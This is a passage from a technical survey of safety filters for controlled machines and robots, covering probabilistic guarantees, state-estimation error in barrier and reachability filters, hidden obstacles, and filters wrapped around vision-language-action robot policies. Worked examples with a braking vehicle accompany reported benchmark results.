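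Calculating the average rise normally requires the probability distribution of the noise. Xue (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, uses a finite set of measured disturbances instead. The resulting guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the risk stays below a stated limit unless the measured disturbances are unrepresentative, and the probability of that is also bounded. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to runs of unlimited length but assumes that the dynamics are known.

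Some methods do not require the dynamics or the noise distribution to be known. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes work by Taheri and Zamani in which neural networks learn both a controller and its certificate from data. Another method, by Lavaei, requires the dynamics to be polynomial, and its guarantee covers a limited number of steps.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also treats both as unknown, but it monitors a learned certificate instead of proving it correct. While the machine runs, the monitor tests whether the observed motion still supports the certificate. The chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor needs enough evidence before it raises an alarm, so the alarm may come after an accident. The certificate applies to one fixed policy,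 such as a fallback, and would not cover a black-box policy that keeps changing.

### Simulating a learned fallback before each action

The last repair applies model predictive shielding, described earlier, to a learned fallback, so it does not rely on the learned safe set. Errors in the fallback then reduce performance but not safety.

Suppose a learned fallback for the wall problem brakes at only 4 m/s². The simulation shows that it needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the filter intervenes 2.5 m earlier than it would with a perfect fallback. If the filter instead used a learned value function that estimated the stopping distance as 9 m, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 3 m/s even under full braking.

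*Certify, Then Select* (2026) applies this idea to diffusion policies, neural networks that generate short sequences of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policy proposes several sequences, and the filter uses predictions to certify those that are safe and leave a backup available. A learned critic, a network that scores the sequences, then chooses among the certified ones. The paper proves that every certified step is safe however wrong the critic is, as long as the robot and any moving hazard stay within set distances of their predicted positions.

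The simulation therefore needs its own error bound. *Certify, Then Select* calibrates the margin for a moving hazard on recorded episodes, which gives a probabilistic guarantee for a whole episode, up to a fixed number of decisions. The guarantee requires that new episodes statistically resemble the recorded ones and that the hazard does not react to the robot. A pedestrian who steps aside for the robot breaks the second condition. The backup plan also protects against a moving hazard for only a limited number of steps, after which the robot needs a new plan.

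## Where does each method need to know the exact state?

All three kinds of filter use the current state every time they check an action, so an error in the state estimate can break the guarantee even if the model and the safe set are perfect. Few machines measure their whole state. A laser rangefinder, for example, measures distance but not speed, and every reading contains some noise. The usual remedy is to bound the error and allow only actions that are safe for every state within the bound.

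### Where the state enters

A Hamilton-Jacobi filter looks up the value function V at the states that could follow the current one. In continuous time, it also uses the gradient of V to find the action that raises V fastest. If the filter has the wrong current state, it looks up the wrong entry in its table of V.

A barrier filter evaluates the barrier h, its gradient and the dynamics at the state x, and combines them into the two coefficients of its constraint, r(x) and c(x). An error in the state can therefore change both the size and direction of the correction.

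A predictive filter uses the measured state only once, as the starting point of its plan, x₀ = x_k. But it computes every later state in the plan from that one, so any measurement error affects the whole plan.

The main reviews mostly do not address this problem. Wabersich and colleagues assume that the filter can measure the state directly. Hsu and colleagues call perfect knowledge of the state "always a simplification". They consider this simplification acceptable in many settings, but not where sensors are very noisy or objects are hidden from view.

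### The wall with a misread gap and speed

Suppose the sensors overestimate the gap to the wall by 1 m and underestimate the closing speed by 0.5 m/s. The least restrictive filter starts braking when the measured gap is 10 m and the measured speed is 10 m/s. The vehicle is actually 9 m away and moving at 10.5 m/s, so it needs 11.025 m to stop and hits the wall at 4.5 m/s.

To be safe for every error of this size, the filter has to assume the smallest possible gap and the highest possible speed:

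p̂ − 1 ≥ (v̂ + 0.5)² / 10,

where the hats mark estimates. At an estimated 10 m/s, it must start braking at an estimated 12.025 m. The extra margin is about 2.03 m, of which 1 m covers the error in the gap and the rest covers the error in the speed. At 20 m/s the same errors require about 3.03 m, so a margin chosen at low speed is too small at high speed.

The wall problem is unusual because full braking is the best response in every dangerous state, so the filter does not need to identify which of the possible states is the true one. In other problems, the possible states may require opposite actions, such as steering left or right around a pillar. The fallback may also depend on the state, in which case it will act on the wrong state.

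### Observers and error bounds

An observer is a program that estimates the state by running a copy of the model alongside the machine and correcting it with each new measurement. The one-variable system used earlier to explain tube control shows how to bound its error. The state follows x⁺ = x + u + w, with a disturbance w of at most 0.1. Now let a sensor report y = x + n, with noise n of at most 0.05. A simple observer is

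x̂⁺ = x̂ + u + 0.5(y − x̂).

Subtracting this from the true dynamics gives the estimation error, e = x − x̂:

e⁺ = 0.5e + w − 0.5n.

If ē is the largest possible error now, the largest possible error at the next step is 0.5ē + 0.125. From an initial uncertainty of 1, the bound falls to 0.625, 0.438 and 0.344, and approaches 0.25. If the initial estimate is exact, the bound rises towards 0.25. With a single variable, the filter could use the sensor reading directly. It needs an observer when the sensors don't measure a variable, such as speed, but the bound follows the same kind of recursion.

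### A predictive filter with an observer

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, build a predictive filter around such a bound. They knew of no earlier predictive safety filter that worked from partial and noisy measurements. At each time step, their filter does the following:

1. It updates the estimate and calculates up to three bounds on its error, of which it uses the smallest. One bound relies only on constants computed in advance, as above. Another also uses the difference between the latest reading and the predicted one. The third comes from an optimisation that fits the last few readings.
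2. It predicts how the error bound will change over the length of the plan.
3. It bounds how far the estimate could stray from the planned path. This second bound grows with the first, because the observer's corrections move the estimate.
4. It searches for a plan that leaves room for both bounds and ends in a known safe set. Among such plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal.

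The limits therefore tighten twice, once for the distance between the plan and the estimate and once for the distance between the estimate and the true state. In the one-variable example, let z be the planned state, and let the controller correct half of the estimated deviation, d = x̂ − z. Then

d⁺ = 0.5d + 0.5(e + n).

With e at most 0.25 and n at most 0.05, d never exceeds 0.3 if it starts at zero. The true state can be another 0.25 away, so it stays within 0.55 of the plan. If the state must not exceed 1, the filter has to plan with a limit of 0.45, compared with 0.8 when the exact state is available. Adding the two distances is slightly too cautious, because they cannot both reach their worst values in the same direction at the same time. An exact calculation gives a largest deviation of 0.45 here, rather than 0.55.

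Brunke and colleagues prove that the machine never breaks its limits if the filter finds a plan at the start, the initial error bound is correct, and the disturbances and noise stay within their bounds. If the filter later finds no full-length plan, it shortens the horizon, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter does.

The test used a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper. The filter could measure the position but not the speed. The position had to stay within 0.85 of the centre, and the mass started at 0.79, moving outwards at 0.7 per second. The policy applied a force that followed a sine wave. The mass broke the limit immediately without the filter, but with it stayed within its limits for all 60 steps, each a quarter of a second long.

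For this system, the calculated error bound shrinks to 0.67 of its value at each step, then grows by up to 2.25 times the size of the disturbance. For a disturbance of size 0.01, the bound rises from zero to 0.023, 0.038 and 0.048 over the first three steps, and eventually approaches 0.068. The bound applies to a weighted combination of the errors in position and speed. The test was easy in some respects, because the initial estimate was exact and the disturbances were small.

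### Checking the barrier at the estimate

The simplest way to adapt a barrier filter is to evaluate its constraint at the estimate and add a margin. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, derive a margin that is large enough. If ē is the largest possible error, their condition is

r(x̂) + c(x̂) · u − ē (L_r + L_α + L_c ‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

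The constants L_r, L_c and L_α limit how fast r, c and α(h) can change with the state. Moving from the estimate to the true state can lower r by at most ēL_r, α(h) by at most ēL_α, and the effect of the action by at most ēL_c‖u‖. So if the condition holds at the estimate, the ordinary barrier condition holds at the true state. The constraint now includes the size of the action, which changes the problem from a quadratic program to a second-order cone program that is still convex.

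As the error grows, the condition can become impossible to meet, because the fixed part of the margin increases and stronger actions become less useful. One extra unit of action gains at most ‖c(x̂)‖ but raises the margin by ēL_c. Once ēL_c is at least as large as ‖c(x̂)‖, no action helps, and the condition can hold only if the machine would be safe without any action.

In the wall example, with speeds up to 12 m/s and the barrier h = p − v²/10 with α(h) = h, the constants are L_r = 1, L_c = 0.2 and L_α = 2.6. At 14 m and 10 m/s, the ordinary filter brakes at 3 m/s². Suppose ē is a bound on the combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gap error in metres and the squared speed error in metres per second. The filter has to brake at 4.1 m/s² when ē = 0.5 and at 5.3 m/s² when ē = 1, and the second is more than the brakes can deliver.

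Yet even in the worst state within an error of 1, the vehicle could stop with about 1.7 m to spare. The condition is too strict because its constants describe the steepest change anywhere up to 12 m/s and it adds up worst cases that do not occur in the same state.

Dean and colleagues note that designers often turn such a constraint into a soft limit, as in predictive filters. This gives up the guarantee.

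### Checking the barrier at every possible state

The filter can instead require the ordinary barrier condition at every state s that the estimate allows:

r(s) + c(s) · u ≥ −α(h(s)) for every possible s.

Each possible state adds one linear constraint on the action, so the acceptable actions still form a convex set. The difficulty is that there are usually infinitely many possible states.

*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) explains that standard robust optimisation handles this problem badly because it treats the coefficients of the constraint as independent unknowns, although both depend on the same unknown state. In the wall example with an error of up to 1, standard robust optimisation would combine the worst r + α(h), which occurs at almost 11 m/s, with the weakest effect of braking on h, which occurs at 9 m/s. It would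 then require 5.1 m/s² of braking, which the vehicle cannot deliver. Checking each possible state as a whole shows that 4.2 m/s² is enough. The paper reformulates the optimisation so that the two coefficients stay linked.

This approach fails differently as the error grows. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar and could be slightly to the left or right of the line through the pillar's centre. It should steer left in the first case and right in the second. There may be no action that is safe in both cases, or the only safe action may be to slow down, so that the robot takes a long time to get past the pillar.

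### A compromise between the two

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, combine the two approaches. Their filter assumes the worst state for the part of the constraint that does not depend on the action, and uses the estimate for the part that does:

min over possible s of [ r(s) + α(h(s)) ] + c(x̂) · u ≥ 0.

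The filter can commit to one side of the pillar because it calculates the effect of steering at a single state. In the wall example, it brakes at 4.6 m/s², which is slightly more than necessary but within the brakes' limits.

The danger is that the action may help less in the true state than it would at the estimate. Rober and colleagues therefore add a check that the filter can run after it has chosen an action u. The most that the action's effect could fall short is

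G(u) = c(x̂) · u − min over possible s of c(s) · u.

If the constraint holds by a margin of at least G(u), the ordinary barrier condition holds at every possible state. If this remains true throughout the run, the machine is guaranteed to stay safe.

A filter with one constraint corrects an action only until the constraint just holds, leaving no margin. While the filter is correcting, this check can therefore pass only if G(u) is zero. In the wall example, G is about 0.9 when the filter brakes at 4.6 m/s², so the check fails even though this braking is sufficient for every possible state. A failed check does not show that the machine is in danger, but the evidence for safety then has to come from tests.

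Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the minimisation. They first trained it to reproduce the worst-case margin, then adjusted it on simulated runs, rewarding it for avoiding collisions while changing the policy's actions as little as possible. This version is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee.

In the first test, a point that could accelerate in two directions had to pass an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. The error was up to 0.5 m in each position coordinate and up to half as large in each speed. Neither new filter had a collision in 1,000 runs at each of six error levels. An earlier barrier filter that adjusts its margin to the error also had no collisions up to a position error of 0.2 m, but it failed increasingly often from 0.3 m. The duality filter was slow to get around the obstacle.

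The second test used a quadrotor with 12 state variables, which also had to stay within limits on its tilt and altitude. The table shows the results for 1,000 runs at a noise setting of 0.3. Without a filter, 81.9% of the runs were unsafe.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Ran out of time | Time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Earlier robust barrier, fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
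| Earlier robust barrier, adjustable margin | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality filter | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Compromise | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise, learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The duality filter was as safe as the new ones, and the difference in time to goal was small. Its main drawback here was that it took about 20 times as long to compute as the compromise filter.

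Rober and colleagues tested the learned version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten trials with an ordinary barrier filter and in none of ten with the learned filter. The researchers had set the error bound to cover the added error and the growing drift, which they had measured in earlier runs.

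### Backup barriers with an estimated state

When the state is uncertain, a barrier filter is more likely to find no acceptable action within the actuator limits. The backup barriers described earlier avoid this problem by simulating a fallback policy. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) extends them to estimated states.

Their filter starts the simulation from the estimate and surrounds the simulated path with a tube that must contain the true one. The whole tube has to satisfy the constraints and end in a small backup set. If the error is at most ē at the start, the width of the tube after τ seconds is

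ē e^{(L_a + L_B ū)τ}.

Here L_a and L_B bound how fast the two parts of the dynamics, a(x) and B(x), change with the state, and ū is the size of the largest fallback action. The exponential makes the tube very wide for long simulations. For linear dynamics, van Wijk and colleagues derive a much narrower tube.

In the wall example, the estimated vehicle is 10 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and stops after two seconds of full braking. The real vehicle starts 1 m closer and 0.5 m/s faster, so after two seconds it is 2 m further ahead than the simulation predicts. It is still moving at 0.5 m/s and needs another 2.5 cm to stop, which gives the margin of 2.025 m found earlier. The general formula gives a tube 8.3 m wide on each side, and the linear formula gives one 2.7 m wide on each side.

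The guarantee must also cover what happens after the machine reaches the backup set. Van Wijk and colleagues assume a known bound on the estimation error inside that set, which could be a place with many visual landmarks if the machine estimates its position with a camera. They design the fallback to keep the machine in the set even when the state estimate is slightly wrong, by treating the difference between the fallback's action at the estimated state and its action at the true state as a disturbance it must withstand.

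If these conditions hold, the true state stays safe as long as the estimate starts in the set that the filter computes. The optimisation may still fail to find an action, though it never did in the simulations. If it fails, the filter can apply the fallback, which is certain to be safe. The researchers left out disturbances to isolate the effect of the estimation error, so the method assumes an exact model.

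### Estimating only what the constraint uses

A filter may not need the whole state. For example, the high-order barrier for the wall required u ≤ p − 2v, so to apply this constraint the filter needs only the value of p − 2v, not the gap and the speed separately.

*Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) develops this idea for linear systems with linear limits. A functional observer estimates only the number in the constraint. An overestimate can let an unsafe action through, while an underestimate only makes the filter more cautious, so the filter subtracts the largest possible overestimate from the estimate. With errors of up to 1 m in p and 0.5 m/s in v, the largest overestimate of p − 2v is 2, so the constraint becomes u ≤ p̂ − 2v̂ − 2.

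The designer's choice of gains determines which number the filter needs, and so how easily an observer can estimate it. Mousavi and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated aircraft whose state consists of its sideslip angle, roll rate and yaw rate. They chose sensors that could not detect one pattern of motion, so no observer's estimate of the full state could converge faster than this pattern died away by itself.

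With gains of 2 and 4, the number in the constraint depended on the hidden pattern, so the filter needed a small observer, whose error halved only about every half second no matter how the designer tuned it. With gains of about 1.39 and 4, the hidden pattern cancelled out, and the filter could calculate the number directly from the sensor readings. Both filters kept the sideslip within its limit of 0.25 degrees, although the pilot's input alone would have raised it to about 1.45 degrees.

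Using the larger gain in the first stage of the barrier gives a larger safe set without changing the constraint that the filter applies. The theory assumes that the linear model is exact, the sensors are noise-free, and an acceptable action always exists.

### Safe sets made of possible states

Checking that every possible state lies in the safe set is not always enough. A robot near a pillar may have a safe action whether it is slightly to the left or slightly to the right, but the right action may depend on which side it is on, and its measurements may not determine that. In principle, the filter should use all the information available to the machine, which Hsu and colleagues call the information state. In the worst-case approach, this is the set of all states consistent with the measurements so far.

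The filter updates this set by predicting which states could follow from those in it, then removing any predicted states that the next measurement rules out. Suppose the current bounds are 13 to 15 m for the gap and 9.5 to 10.5 m/s for the speed. After the vehicle coasts for a tenth of a second, the gap must be between 11.95 and 14.05 m. If the sensor then reads 13.5 m and is accurate to within 1 m, the gap must also be between 12.5 and 14.5 m. Together, these bounds put the gap between 12.5 and 14.05 m.

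An information-space safe set contains the sets of possible states from which a single policy can avoid failure, whichever state is the true one. The policy may react to later measurements. For example, it could slow a robot down until measurements show which side of a pillar the robot is on.

Computing such a safe set is far harder than computing an ordinary one. A grid with 10,000 cells has 2^10,000 possible subsets. Storing only an upper and a lower limit for each variable reduces the problem but still doubles the number of variables, so a system with six variables, about the limit for an ordinary grid, would have twelve. According to Hsu and colleagues, the probabilistic version is also generally intractable, so researchers have to approximate it.

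### A reachability filter for uncertain states

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, avoid this calculation by using the ordinary value function and changing only the filter's test. Let S be the current set of possible states. The filter accepts the proposed action if

Φ(S, u) = min over s in S and w in W of V(f(s, u, w))

is zero or more. Otherwise it applies the action that makes Φ as large as possible.

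To rule out the pillar problem, the proof requires that, near the edge of the safe set, changing the action in one particular direction does not lower V at any of the possible states. The set of possible states must also be small enough for this condition to apply, and the filter has to check this while the machine runs. The proof covers only actions that are a single number.

Under these conditions, the filter's correction is always at least as good for the true state as an action known to be safe there. In the wall example, more braking never makes an approaching vehicle less safe, so the filter brakes fully. With errors of 1 m and 0.5 m/s, it starts braking at an estimated distance of 12.025 m. The guarantee holds even if a poor measurement suddenly enlarges the set so much that Φ becomes negative for every action, because the true state was safe before and the filter is already applying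 the best action for it.

Rober and colleagues designed the filter for machines that use a neural network to estimate their state from camera images, which an attacker could alter to change the estimate. At each step, a verification program assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel and calculates the range of estimates the network could have produced from the unaltered image. The filter widens this range by the network's own largest error.

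In a simulation, an aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the centre of the runway. Small changes to its camera images steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but it stayed on the runway with the filter. The calculation took about 32 milliseconds per step, within the control cycle of 100 milliseconds.

The restriction to a single-number action matters in practice. When Rober, Jia and How tested this filter on an obstacle task with a two-part action, it caused collisions and often failed to decide in time which side to pass on.

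### Obstacles out of sight

Occlusion is a different kind of uncertainty, because the robot may know its own position and speed exactly but not what is behind a corner. In a static environment, Hsu and colleagues' rule from earlier solves the problem by requiring that the robot can always stop within space it has already seen to be free. This works because the known free space can only grow, so an emergency stop that was possible before a new measurement is still possible after it. For this to hold, the robot's perception system must never label occupied space as free.

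A vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² and see 40 m ahead may travel at up to 20 m/s under this rule. If another vehicle could emerge from behind a corner at that distance and approach at 10 m/s, the limit falls to about 12.4 m/s, at which the first vehicle can just stop before the two meet. If the other vehicle did not stop, the first would still need room to get out of its way.

Assuming that anything could emerge at any speed would make most driving impossible. Hsu and colleagues describe a method by Koschi and Althoff that uses road layout and traffic rules to limit where hidden vehicles could be. Another method, by Laine and colleagues, extends Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to cases where the robot might lose sight of an object it is tracking. The fallbacks in these methods are "eyes-closed", meaning they do not respond to anything the robot sees later. They are safe but more cautious than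 necessary.

Zhang and Fisac include future observations in the calculation and treat the problem as a game against a pursuer who starts out hidden. Their filter checks whether the robot would see any hidden pursuer while it could still avoid a collision. This lets the robot take a path that improves its view, such as a wider turn around a corner. A later version, which uses a learned model to predict hidden road users, handles larger problems but loses the guarantee.

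### Where the error bound comes from

All the guarantees for estimated states depend on a correct bound on the estimation error, which common estimators do not provide by themselves. A Kalman filter, the standard observer for noisy systems, returns an estimate and a standard deviation. It normally assumes Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. If the assumed noise matches the real noise, about 0.27% of estimates are wrong by more than three standard deviations. At ten estimates per second, that is once every 37 seconds on average. Van Wijk and colleagues point out that engineers can derive a firm bound for some Kalman filters, but only by assuming a limit on the noise.

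The error bound is harder to justify for learned perception. Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement determines the state uniquely, but a single camera image does not determine a vehicle's speed. The verification program in *GUARDIAN* bounds how much an attacker can change the network's estimate, but not how inaccurate the estimate was before the attack. That error has to be estimated by calibration after training, and tests in clear weather do not show how large it could become in fog.

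## Can a filter protect a policy that acts from camera images?

Filters have sharply reduced collisions and spills by policies that act from camera images, but the available guarantees depend on correct perception or cover only part of the filter. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", into robot motions. It does not output the positions and speeds that a filter needs. Some failures are also hard to express as a formula. The gap to a wall is a single number, but it is hard to write down which positions and speeds of a robot arm will make an open bag of sweets spill.

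Some researchers rebuild the geometry of the scene from images and apply an ordinary barrier filter to the robot's motion. Others learn a latent state, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the images, and look for the safe set among the possible latent states.

### From an image to a barrier

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, present the first system to put a control barrier function around a vision-language-action model. Their system, AEGIS, prepares the barrier in four steps:

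1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector finds that object in the image.
3. Depth readings from two viewpoints turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space. The system discards the fifth of the points farthest from the centre, as likely errors, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
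4. The system fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.

The barrier h is the gap between the two ellipsoids. To calculate it, the filter places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the distance from the plane to the obstacle. If the distance is positive, the plane separates the two. The filter keeps tilting the plane towards the angle that gives the largest distance.

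The action is the gripper's velocity, which directly affects ḣ, so the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program. With the chosen α(h) = 10h, the gripper may approach at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 2 cm away, but only 0.1 m/s at 1 cm. Correcting the motion this late requires the arm's low-level controller to change the velocity almost immediately.

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks. The obstacle stands near the target object in half of the scenes and blocks the robot's path in the other half. They filtered π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, in 1,600 episodes. Filtering raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9% and the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%. When the robot could move the gripper but not rotate it, filtering raised the collision-free share from 18.7% to 77.9% and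 the completed share from 50.9% to 68.1%.

More tasks succeeded with the filter because obstacles the robot knocks over often block the target. But on the longest tasks, when the gripper could rotate, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the policy may not recover.

Their theorem guarantees that the gripper never touches the obstacle if the system has identified the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The collisions that still occurred in 31% of episodes do not contradict the theorem. Hu and colleagues attribute them to misidentified or misplaced obstacles, to discarded points that belonged to the obstacle, and to contact with the rest of the arm, which the filter does not protect. Discarding a fifth of the points can break the theorem's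 assumption by leaving part of the obstacle, such as the spout of a jug, outside its ellipsoid.

### Finding the target in the policy's attention

AEGIS identifies and locates the obstacle only once, at the start, because the vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. If the obstacle then moves, the filter avoids its original position rather than its current one.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow step by reading the target from the policy itself. A transformer network such as π0.5 contains many attention heads, which determine how much weight each part of the image receives. The researchers recorded every head over four episodes and picked the one that gave the most weight to the object the robot was approaching.

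At each step, the filter adds up this head's attention to each object over the last few images and divides the total by the object's area, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. The object with the clearly highest score is the target, and every other object is an obstacle. If no score is clearly highest, the filter treats all the objects as obstacles. A separate network tracks where each object is.

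Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole filter takes 49, just within the 50-millisecond control cycle.

Park, Zhang and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared their filter with one that received the obstacle's true outline at the start and never updated it. On average across the four task groups, the fixed filter had collisions in 70.8% of episodes and their filter in 26.9%. With stationary obstacles, the fixed filter had fewer collisions (20.8% against 27.4%) because its exact outline stayed correct.

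This design no longer treats the policy as a black box. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, such as a wine glass instead of a cup, the filter stops protecting the glass. The researchers chose the attention head by experiment, so another policy would need its own search for a suitable head.

### Moving hazards and the rest of the arm

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the quadratic program. The filter follows a moving hazard by tracking small image patches from frame to frame and shifting the hazard's ellipsoid to match, without detecting the object again.

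The tests covered six patterns of hazard motion, including a stationary hazard, with 624 episodes each. An episode counted as a collision if the hazard moved more than 1 mm from where it should have been. The filter reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. The share of episodes with a recorded contact between robot and hazard fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

Perception errors explain only part of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the hazard moved 300 mm away, the collision rate was 30.3% with the hazard's position frozen at the start and 22.4% with tracking. It was still 18.4% when the simulator supplied the exact shape and motion. Several approximations remain in that case:

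- The barrier condition leaves out the hazard's own velocity.
- The filter only approximately predicts how the wrist and forearm will move.
- The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoid.
- If the quadratic program has no solution, the filter applies the policy's original action.

Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore describe the reduction in collisions as an empirical result and suggest adding bounds on the perception error, like those in the previous section. In tests on hardware, a small robot arm touched a hand-carried hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

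Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and anything it is holding. They do not fit ellipsoids. Depth sensors mark which small cubes of the workspace are occupied, and the system then solves Poisson's equation in the free space:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface and f negative.

The solution is smooth and positive throughout the free space, so it can serve as a barrier around obstacles of any shape. For example, in one dimension with f = −2, the solution between walls at 0 and d is h = y(d − y), which is zero at both walls and largest halfway between them.

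The filter imposes the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm's surface. It enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of these points to cover the surface between them. When the gripper picks something up, the filter adds points around that object. It uses a grid of 3 cm cubes for the whole workspace and a grid of 1 cm cubes around the task. One update takes about 8.5 milliseconds, compared with 262 milliseconds when 1 cm cubes are used everywhere.

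On SafeLIBERO, the robot avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes with this filter and in 76.7% when the filter ignored the held object. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under the same rules. With AEGIS, the robot avoided collisions in 73.0% of episodes but completed 68.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% with the new filter. The share of tasks completed without a collision was about the same, 54.4% with AEGIS and 52.1% with the new filter, so in these tests the extra protection mostly turned collisions into unfinished tasks.

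The table shows how each filter changed the results of π0.5. The tests used different scenes and different definitions of a collision, so the rows can't be used to rank the filters.

| Filter | What it protects | Obstacles | Episodes | Collisions, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gripper | Stationary | 1,600 | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
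| Park, Zhang and colleagues | Gripper | Moving | 800 | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Mostly moving | 3,744 | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | Stationary | 1,600 | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee, like that of AEGIS, is conditional. It holds only if the occupancy map contains every obstacle, the held object slips no farther than an assumed distance, and the arm closely follows the commanded velocities. In the simulations, they used the simulator's labels in place of the step that names the obstacle. They also showed a trial on a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, in which the robot moved a banana to a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. An obstacle hidden from all the sensors would still be missing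 from the map.

### Training a filter inside a world model

A map of occupied space can't show whether a bag is about to spill. Latent safety filters, which Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced in 2025, learn to recognize such failures from examples. They use a world model, which consists of an encoder that turns images into a latent state z and a network that predicts the next latent state from z and an action a.

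Training takes four steps:

1. Engineers record the robot acting, including some failures, and train the world model on the recordings.
2. People label each image according to whether it shows a failure, such as sweets on the table.
3. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to be positive for safe images and negative for failures. It takes the place of the safety margin g.
4. Reinforcement learning runs inside the world model, where imagined spills do no harm. It learns a value Q(z, a) for each action and a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest value.

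The value should satisfy

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) },

where z′ is the predicted next state and γ is slightly below 1. This is the reachability recursion from earlier with some discounting of the future. It has no adversary, so it doesn't prepare the filter for the worst disturbance.

While the robot works, the filter encodes the current images and checks the value of the proposed action. If the value is above a small threshold ε, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the fallback takes over. Unlike the earlier neural value functions, which took a known physical state as input, this one also depends on whether the encoder has kept the right information.

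### A smoother latent filter

This switching rule can prevent failures by stopping the task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) wanted the filter to make small corrections instead, but found that the usual training produces values unsuitable for this.

One problem is the classifier. It jumps almost directly from "safe" to "failure", so most actions get the same high value until the last moment, and the filter can't tell which are safer. The researchers prove that if the margin ℓ changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of distance, the value function changes by at most

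L_ℓ · max { 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) },

where L_f limits how fast the dynamics can pull neighbouring states apart and γL_f must be below 1. They therefore train ℓ to change gradually between safe and failed examples. This needs no extra labels.

The other problem is that reinforcement learning mostly tries the fallback's cautious actions, so it estimates the values of the task policy's actions poorly. Nakamura and colleagues therefore take half of the training runs from the task policy.

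The new filter accepts an action if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α (Q(z, a_safe) − ε),

where a_safe is the fallback's action and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.85, an action may give up at most 15% of the available margin. The filter samples thousands of actions, keeps those that pass and applies the one most like the policy's proposal. Checking 7,600 actions takes about 10 milliseconds. If none pass, the fallback acts.

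The new filter was tested on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the robot spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. With the switching filter, it never spilled, but it succeeded in only 38% and stalled in the rest. With the new filter, it never spilled and succeeded in 80%.

There were no spills in 60 trials, so by the earlier sampling formula we can be 95% confident that the spill rate is below about 5% for that mix of starting positions. This bound comes from measurement, and Nakamura and colleagues state that their learned latent states, dynamics and values rule out a formal guarantee.

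### Showing the filter what to avoid

The filters above learn one kind of failure during training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the failure after training with a picture, for example of objects lying in a part of the table that should stay clear.

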